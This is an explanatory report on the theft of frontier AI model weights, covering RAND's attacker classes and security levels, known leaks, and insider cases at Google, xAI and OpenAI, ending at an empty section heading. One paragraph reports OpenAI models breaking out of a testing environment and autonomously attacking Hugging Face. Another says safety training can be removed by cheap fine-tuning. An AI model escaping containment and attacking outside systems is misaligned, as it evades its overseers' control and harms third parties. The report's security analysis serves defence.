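# Theft of Frontier AI Model Weights: Cyberattacks, Insider Threats and Voluntary Commitments

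## What are model weights, and what would a thief gain from them?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a leading model, and they store the resulting weights in files. Anyone who copies those files and has suitable computers can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. This makes the files a target for criminals, foreign governments and dishonest employees. In 2023, several AI companies promised the White House that they would protect their models' weights.

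Concern centres on frontier models, which the American research organisation RAND (2024) defines in *Securing AI Model Weights* as those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time.

### From training to a file

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units with connections running from one layer to the next. A weight is the strength of one of these connections. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that training is a long series of corrections to the weights. Software gives the network an example, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

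Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge. Developers then adjust the same weights in post-training to sharpen particular skills and teach the model to decline dangerous requests. Because the refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else, anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals too.

After training, a model's weights are numbers stored on a disk like any other data. A copy works as well as the original, and copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. Security specialists call copying data out of a protected system without permission "exfiltration".

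How big are the files? Take an illustrative model with one trillion weights and give each weight one byte of storage:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

A pocket-sized drive holds that much. The actual file size depends on how precisely the developer stores each number. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. They fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, or about 1.4 terabytes after software rounds them to half a byte each, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重*, a report for a Chinese technology news site.

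RAND considers the weights' large size an advantage for defenders, because several terabytes leaving a network are easier to spot or stop than a short document. Defenders don't have this advantage with a model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together, because an engineer can memorize it.

### Where the copies are

A company seldom has only one copy of a model's weights. Training clusters save intermediate versions so that a hardware fault does not wipe out weeks of work. The servers that answer users also need the weights, and a popular model runs on many servers. Companies keep backups too. A company that rents its computers from a cloud provider has copies in buildings the provider or another company runs, and researchers who test or modify a model may want a copy on the machines they work with. In 2024, RAND urged companies to gather all copies onto a few monitored systems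 and to cut the number of people with access. It described both as urgent steps that the frontier companies had not yet fully taken.

To produce an answer, chips have to read a model's weights from memory and calculate with them, so the model can't be used if every copy of the weights is locked away. A working copy must sit in a running machine, and if the model serves the public, that machine must also take requests over the internet at all hours. Developers can still restrict some access to the weights, since users need only the model's answers, and RAND found that even inside a company most work does not require free access to read the full weights.

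Some people do need that access, and they could become insiders. In security, an insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it or whom someone else exploits.

### Release, leak and theft

Some developers publish open weights, which anyone can download. Moonshot AI, for example, offers the complete files for *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* under its own licence on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. There is no point in guarding individual copies of a model once its developer has published it, so theft is a problem for closed weights, which the developer keeps while users reach the model through an app or a programming interface.

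A developer cannot recall a model's weights once they have been published or stolen. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it had published the model's weights, which people now download more than three million times a month.

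Release, however, gives the developer time to prepare. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights. The model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws fell modestly, from 90.5% to 81.0%, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement. A thief would get the model without even that much preparation. A stolen model may also be available only to the people who took it, so other researchers couldn't examine it for flaws as they can a published one.

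Leaks fall somewhere between the two. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Two terms from information security help distinguish the harms. Confidentiality means nobody can read or copy the weights without permission. Integrity means nobody has secretly altered the weights, or the data and code behind them. A theft breaches confidentiality but may leave integrity intact, in which case the company's own copy runs exactly as it did before.

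### What the thief gets

The most obvious gain for a thief is avoiding the cost of developing the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says in an interview that these sums leave out much of the spending on talent and infrastructure (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). The weights capture the results of all the computing, data and unpublished improvements in method that went into the training run.

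Running a trained model is cheap compared with training it. RAND estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that price, the money reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens, or well over ten trillion words.

A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block suspicious requests with separate filtering programs, check who its customers are and close accounts. It does all of this on its own servers, so none of these safeguards come with stolen weights. Casper and colleagues note that even when a developer ships filters with an open model, anyone who controls the machine can easily switch them off.

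Stolen weights still contain the model's trained-in refusals, but these have proved easy to remove by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small set of new examples. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the early experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 in computing. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with only about a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

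Those experiments used models that are now several generations old, and a much larger model costs more to retrain. Developers have also looked for safeguards that survive tampering. The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that this can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times as well as defences added after training, though the model may lose useful abilities. Casper and colleagues still conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make the work burdensome. That burden is unlikely to deter a thief who has avoided spending hundreds of millions of dollars to develop a model.

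A thief could also use the weights to look for ways to attack the official service. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers can study open weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models, because nobody monitors or limits their experiments. A thief would be studying the closed model itself, and could then try any attack that worked on the stolen copy against the official service.

### What limits the gain

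To run terabytes of weights, a thief needs data-centre chips, several for one working copy and many more to serve a large number of users. Even at its smallest, Kimi K3.1 Pro is too large for practically any single machine with consumer graphics cards, as 问舟 points out. The thief also needs people who can get an unfamiliar model working, perhaps without the full details of its architecture, which the weights only partly reveal. Nevo calls these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. That seems right for a government or a large company, but less obviously so for an amateur, who might have no way to run the stolen files.

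The other limit is age, because frontier models go out of date fast and open-weight models follow close behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by taking an open model's score on a combined index of tests and finding the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

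By this measure, someone who steals the best public model gains a lead of about three months over the best model anyone can download for free. Nevo suggested in 2024 that theft might advance an attacker by years. That estimate now looks too high for a model already on sale, unless the attacker has some reason not to use open models.

Three months is an average over many abilities, though, and estimates vary with the tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. An undated analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, even unintentionally, so the longer figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar work. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are also uneven.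 According to the Korean summary of its launch, it scored 65.7% on one test of computer tasks, against 66.4% for a leading closed model, but only 31.5% against 65.0% on another, which involves rebuilding entire programs. Someone who wants a particular ability may therefore gain much more from a theft than the three-month average suggests.

The value of stolen weights also depends on what the thief wants. For a country or company seeking an economic advantage, a stolen model loses value as rivals release better ones. This matters much less to someone planning an attack. Nevo said this case worried him most, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one. Limited hardware also matters less to an attacker, since a single attack may take far less computing power than a commercial service.

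All these estimates of the lag compare open models with closed ones that the public can already use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who took one of those would have a longer lead. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open model catches up three months after that. Someone who stole the weights on the first day would have a seven-month lead over the open model, and for the first four months nobody else outside the company could use the stolen model.

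Companies sometimes withhold a model because of what it can do. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, April 2026) reported that Claude Mythos was the first model Anthropic had publicly judged too risky for general release. A thief would get such a model despite that decision, and before others had prepared for its abilities. A copy from early in development might have no refusals to remove, since developers add those after pre-training, although it would also lack some of the finished model's skill. The copies most worth stealing may therefore be on training and research machines, months before any customer uses the model.

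## Who could steal the weights from outside, and have they?

A defence that stops a hobbyist from stealing a company's weights may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service. RAND wrote its 2024 report partly to give companies and governments common terms for that difference, and those terms are still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's classes of attacker to the theft of unpublished research methods. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* reports on assessments that graded two leading companies against RAND's security levels.

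### How RAND made its estimates

The RAND team interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists in national security, six experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. The team also read academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and press coverage.

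From this material, RAND listed 38 routes by which someone could reach a model's weights and copy them. It included a route if it found evidence that attackers had used it successfully against real digital systems. It also included a few newer routes that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few that several experts knew of from cases that never became public. RAND says that attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 routes somewhere.

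The experts then estimated how likely different attackers were to succeed by each route. They saw draft scores, raised objections, and could argue about the numbers in person at workshops.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into operational capacity (OC) classes by what they can bring to a single operation. The figures below are rough upper limits for each class.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
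|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited training, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists, and hackers who try targets at random |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone, and skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, and insiders |
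| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The classes lie on a continuous scale, so a real attacker may fall between two of them.

RAND's OC3 category includes both disgruntled researchers and criminal syndicates. A researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but already has access that the syndicate would have to work to get. RAND groups them because a company would need to spend about as much to defend itself against either.

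State attackers also have advantages that money alone can't buy, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications. OC5 operations can use methods years ahead of public knowledge. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year. That scale is plausible, since American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to documents that the Washington Post published. North Korea, a much poorer country, allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations.

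### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND divides the routes into nine categories.

| Category | Routes | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using a known flaw in software that the company has not updated |
| Misusing genuine credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Forging a digital certificate that the system trusts |
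| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a spare copy of the weights on a less secure machine |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Planting malicious code in AI software that the company uses |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a communications line |
| Physical access | 7 | Leaving a rigged device where an employee will plug it in |
| Supply chain | 3 | Breaking into a supplier that holds sensitive information |
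| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Most of these methods are ordinary ways of breaking into a company and need no knowledge of AI. The breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. In 2022, an attacker deceived Uber staff to get in and to get past a second login check. Lapsus$, a loose group with teenage members, stole sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung.

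Physical attacks can be cheap too. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device, and says even many security experts don't realise how easy such tools are to get. At the other extreme, RAND lists a military takeover of the building, which it gives a chance above 20% only for OC5.

Attackers often combine routes. The people who stole customer data from the American retailer Target first broke into its heating and air conditioning supplier. They used the supplier's access to enter Target's network, then reached more sensitive systems. A company can have excellent software security and still lose data through a contractor, an office door or a forgotten backup. RAND stresses that spending more on one category of security does not make up for a gap in another.

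Two of the AI-specific routes involve no break-in. In model extraction, an attacker tries to work out the weights from the model's answers. In distillation, the attacker trains another model on those answers to imitate the original. In 2024, RAND rated both as difficult, giving even OC5 attackers, its most capable category, at best a 40–60% chance of success.

### How the odds change with the attacker

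RAND scored every route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points. Two of the routes show how much the attacker matters. Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up access, for example with a fake login page. Candidate placement means getting one's own agent hired by the company. Converted into percentages, RAND's scores for them are:

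| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Candidate placement | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |

An amateur has roughly even odds of fooling someone at an average technology company, because each attempt takes few resources and the attacker can try hundreds of employees. Placing an agent requires an organisation willing to wait and a person who can pass as a qualified recruit. RAND thinks even major criminal groups would usually fail at this, while a determined state would usually succeed.

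Across the whole list, more capable attackers have more routes that RAND estimates have above a 60% chance of success. OC1 attackers have none, OC2 two, OC3 13, OC4 18 and OC5 29.

Part of the jump comes from zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, so keeping software up to date doesn't protect against them. A single zero-day sells for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An OC2 attacker could spend the entire budget on the cheapest one, while a state may have dozens to choose from. Chinese law, for instance, requires people to report newly found flaws to the state before they tell the company whose product is affected. RAND argues that defending against 50 zero-days is a different problem from defending against two, because the attacker can use some of them to defeat the monitoring and backup defences that would have caught the others.

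It would be a mistake to read the scores as the odds of a theft. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain. Suppose a theft takes four independent steps and the attacker has an 80% chance at each:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The chance of completing the theft is then about 41%. Repeated attempts push the other way. If ten attackers each have a 20% chance of completing a theft, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

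1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

A company that many people want to rob can't take much comfort from a low score for any single attempt.

### Five levels of protection

RAND then defined five security levels (SLs), based on what a company would need to stop each class of attacker. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 most standard operations by leading state agencies. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system whose owner could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

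The scores largely determine which safeguards each level includes. A defence against a particular route usually first appears at the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of succeeding by that route. Even amateurs can trick people out of their passwords, so SL1 includes a second login check, and SL2 adds physical security keys that resist such tricks. Planted recruits become a realistic danger only at OC4, and occasional tests of employees' integrity first appear at SL4.

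Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. At SL2, the weights must stay on servers and off employees' own devices. At SL3, even authorised staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an attacker must get through two independent layers of defence. RAND asks for four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL5 also requires the weights to be kept on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving users.

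In 2024, RAND said that no company could yet reach SL5, and that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable states. It thought some of the missing measures might take about five years to develop and put in place, probably with help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. If the pessimists are right, a company could meet every SL5 requirement and still lose its weights to a state that wanted them badly enough.

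### How far to trust the numbers

All the scores are expert judgement, because nobody has a record of enough attempts on frontier weights to calculate a success rate. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The authors chose scores that were roughly at what they judged to be the centre of opinion, and disregarded claims that a route was infeasible if known attacks had already disproved them.

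The experts agreed most about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, OC1 to OC3. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, suppliers, spies and wiretaps, and about what states can do, so the estimates are least reliable for the attackers that governments worry about most. On the AI-specific routes, most of the experts agreed that they didn't know.

The scores could be too high for a frontier company, because they are based on an average technology firm with only SL1 protection. RAND was more concerned that they might be too low. Several of its national security experts said the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public, so an estimate based on publicly known attacks would miss most of them. RAND also assumed the attacker was a foreign state working in secret. A company would find it considerably harder to defend itself against its own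 government if that government were prepared to use force or legal powers.

The scores are also more than two years old, and RAND marked seven routes as likely to change very quickly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. AI systems have since carried out attacks themselves. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI said its models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models had broken out of a testing environment, according to *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026). *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry) argues that expert assessments and cybersecurity tests had already given reason to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack.

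RAND rated attackers by their staff, time and budget. If a model can do some of the work of a skilled hacker, one person with little money may now be able to attempt what RAND expected of a team. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so the overall effect on the chance of a successful theft is unclear. RAND's ranking of attacker classes probably still holds, but the gap between an OC2 and an OC3 attacker may be much smaller than it was in 2024.

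### What outsiders have taken so far

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. According to the New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, so the theft did not include weights. OpenAI's executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

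Microsoft, which develops AI models and runs other companies' models in its data centres, has disclosed more than one intrusion into its email systems. In January 2024, it announced that a Russian state group had been reading the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. The intruders took emails and attachments, and Microsoft later said they had also accessed some source code. In the January announcement, Microsoft said it had no evidence that they had accessed its AI systems.

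In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted them on the internet forum 4chan, where anybody could download them. A model from Mistral leaked online in a similar way in January 2024. The company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had received early access. These are the two leaks that RAND cited.

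The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, found no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft as of December 2025. This is consistent with what happened to LLaMA, because the report treats theft and leakage as two different ways for closed weights to escape. Meta had deliberately given LLaMA to many outside researchers, and the person who posted it didn't need to break into anything, so it counts as a leak. The distinction matters when judging whether Meta's computers were secure, but Meta lost control of the files for good either way. Frontier weights have therefore escaped, but no one has publicly confirmed that an intruder took them from a company's own systems.

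The clearest case since then involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too risky for general release. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would let a limited set of organisations test the model, and members of a private online group were using it the same day. Bloomberg broke the story on April 21, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration. According to SiliconANGLE's (2026) account of the Bloomberg report, the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic.

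The group still had to find the model. Fortune (2026) reports that they guessed its location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The guess was a web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The information from Mercor contained no weights, but it helped strangers find one of the most closely restricted models in the world.

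The group gained use of Mythos, but nothing in these accounts suggests that they copied its weights. Anthropic could end their access by cancelling credentials or moving the model, but neither step would have stopped someone who already had the files. The company told reporters that it had found no sign of activity beyond the contractor's environment or of any effect on its own systems. EM360Tech noted that it was still unknown what the users had asked the model to do, whether they had saved or shared the answers, and whether they had reached other unreleased models, among other things. Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks.

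RAND would class the contractor as an insider, which puts this group of enthusiasts in OC3 even though they had modest means and needed no zero-days.

No public report up to early December 2026 appears to confirm that an outsider has stolen a frontier model's weights. But in September 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They did it as part of security testing, but a hostile group that found the same way in would have had no reason to announce it.

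### What the lack of known thefts shows

Copying the weights leaves the original files in place, so a company may learn of a theft only if someone notices the data leaving or the thief reveals it.

A company that does discover a breach may not disclose it. The public learned about the OpenAI intrusion more than a year after the company's employees did, and only because a newspaper reported it. In September, Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most may be minor or unrelated to weights, but no company has published accounts of nearly that many.

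How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Let p be the chance, before considering the public record, that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights. Let d be the chance that the public would have heard about it by now. If the public has heard of no theft, the chance that one has happened anyway is:

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 30%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and nine in ten thefts become public, the silence lowers the chance of a hidden theft from 30% to about 4%. If only one in ten becomes public, the chance falls only to about 28%, so the silence is almost no evidence against a theft.

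The right value of d depends on the thief. Someone who posts the files online, as happened with LLaMA, makes the loss obvious within hours. A criminal who demands a ransom has to tell the victim, who might pay and keep quiet, though that is hard when many employees know. The lack of any known theft of a leading closed model is therefore fairly good evidence that no vandal has stolen and published one, and weaker evidence that no criminal has tried to sell one.

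A state that wanted to use a stolen model itself would have good reason to hide the theft. It could run the weights in its own data centres, where outsiders wouldn't see them, and keep its access to the company's systems so it could steal the next model. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them. The most capable closed models of 2026 are only months old, so a theft of their weights might not have been discovered yet.

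The lack of public reports may also mean that no theft has happened. Moving terabytes out of a company unnoticed is difficult, and some states may have decided that a theft isn't worth the risk when open models are only about three months behind on average. These explanations are plausible, but the public record isn't enough to rule out a theft that nobody has noticed.

Even organizations that specialize in secrecy have failed to notice the loss of digital secrets. RAND describes how Chinese hackers obtained the US National Security Agency's secret method of exploiting a software flaw and used it for at least four years before anyone found out.

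## What have insiders done, and how can a company guard against them?

Within a week of starting, an employee or contractor may have what an outside attacker has to obtain: a password, access to the network and knowledge of where the weights are. The login is genuine, the laptop belongs to the company, and the files may be ones the person works with every day, so defences designed to detect outsiders have nothing to detect.

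Three recent legal cases concern engineers at leading American AI companies. None is publicly known to have involved model weights, but they show how long an insider can go unnoticed and how hard it is to prove whom an insider was working for.

### Five kinds of insider

An insider's motive affects which safeguards might work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes motives ranging from personal grievance and ideology to espionage or sabotage for a foreign state.

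Recruited insiders work for someone outside the company, who can supply whatever they lack, such as hacking tools, money or a safe place to live afterwards. For example, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, two employees of the social media company Twitter gave Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. The officials didn't need to hack Twitter because the employees could look up the information for them. A jury convicted one of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, in August 2022.

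Delaney and colleagues say that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend themselves against insiders who have a state's help. Anthropic, for example, wrote in its February 2026 risk report that defending against such insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

Coerced insiders act under threat, perhaps against relatives in another country. A background check doesn't identify them, because they have no hidden loyalty and may have been excellent employees for years. The threat may also begin long after the company hired them.

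Self-interested insiders want a better job or material for their own company. They may have no outside contact for an investigator to discover, at least at first. They often believe they have some right to work they helped create, which makes it easier for them to justify making the first copy.

Disgruntled insiders want to hurt their employer or act on a belief, such as the view that everyone should have the technology. Someone who plans to publish the weights doesn't need to stay hidden for long, so monitoring that reports the next morning would be too late. The threat of prison may not deter someone who expects to be caught.

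Careless insiders mean no harm, but they reuse passwords, keep spare copies of the weights on poorly protected machines or lend their logins to friends. Outside attackers depend on such mistakes. Once they have an employee's credentials, the company's systems treat them as that employee.

One person can move between these groups. An engineer who copies files for a start-up may later accept money from a foreign investor, and a careless employee may give a blackmailer leverage.

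### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. A jury found that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). Prosecutors said the material described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. Some of it covered the designs of Google's own chips, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

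Prosecutors said that within weeks of the first uploads, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese AI start-up. By early 2023 he was setting up his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive.

Prosecutors said in the 2024 indictment that he copied text from Google's files into the notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google found the uploads only in late December 2023, when it searched his network history after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of another company.

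A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors added charges in February 2025. A jury convicted him on January 29, 2026, of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

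On August 20, less than seven months after Ding's convictions, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him on all seven counts of economic espionage. That crime requires proof that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would, and Chhabria ruled that the evidence didn't show this. He upheld the trade secret convictions, each of which carries up to ten years in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reported in October that the United States had imposed sanctions on five Chinese organisations tied to Ding.

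The courts have found Ding guilty of theft, but not of spying for China. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". For companies, this may be the more worrying part of the ruling, because the theft still went on for about eleven months at Google, one of the world's most technically capable companies.

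Weights would have been harder to take in this way. If each of the 2,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes, a generous figure for text, the whole collection would be:

2,000 × 100 kilobytes = 200 megabytes

A one-terabyte model is 5,000 times as large as Ding's files and too large to paste into a notes application. A limit on outbound data that would stop such a model might still let Ding's files through.

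### xAI and Xuechen Li

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in a federal court in California. It alleged that he had copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system before leaving for a job at OpenAI, and that he had tried to hide this by renaming files and deleting logs. The suit is civil, so it can't lead to a criminal conviction.

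xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through former xAI employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit on June 15, 2026. She said that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to misappropriate trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once, and the judge did not allow it another attempt, as Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reported.

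The ruling was about OpenAI's conduct and did not decide xAI's separate claims against Li, so it doesn't establish whether he took anything. The accounts of the case refer to confidential information and trade secrets but don't mention weights.

Engineers often move between AI companies. The law lets them use general skills in a new job but not a former employer's trade secrets, and the two can be hard to tell apart when the secret is a method someone has used every day for two years. Weights are a simpler case, because nobody can memorize them and a departing engineer has no innocent reason to keep a copy.

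### The recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, staff at OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at the company since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) gives these details from the Justice Department's statement.

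Alfozan has not stood trial, and everything in the next two paragraphs is an allegation. Prosecutors say he planted the recorder on or about September 28. From mid-August to mid-September, they say, he had asked a workplace productivity tool where leaders met, how many people the rooms held and what was on the leaders' calendars. In late September, someone used a chatbot account that prosecutors associate with his wife to ask about building, hiding and remotely operating a recorder.

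The conference room had no camera when the recorder was placed there, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Cameras elsewhere had shown Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, although he wasn't authorized to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed him on October 5 entering and checking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a second recorder.

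OpenAI dismissed him and said on October 13, early in the investigation, that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have since said that he uploaded files to the storage service Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because confidential files can be something other than weights or code.

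The alleged link to Saudi Arabia is the least settled part of the case. The first Justice Department statement did not accuse any government. Deccan Chronicle's *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026) reports that on October 19, prosecutors asked a judge to keep Alfozan in custody and alleged that he had Saudi backing. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that, according to prosecutors, a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave the country that month.

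The judge first held Alfozan in custody, then ruled on November 24 that he could leave jail on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), his lawyers had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, and prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete. The judge cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The bail ruling doesn't settle whether he is guilty, and he still faces the original charge.

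Prosecutors say that meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's technical progress. If the allegations are true, a recorder there could have captured valuable information without anyone accessing a computer that holds weights. Someone planning a later theft might also learn from the recordings which staff can access the weights, and so whom to bribe or trick.

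### Years of warnings at OpenAI

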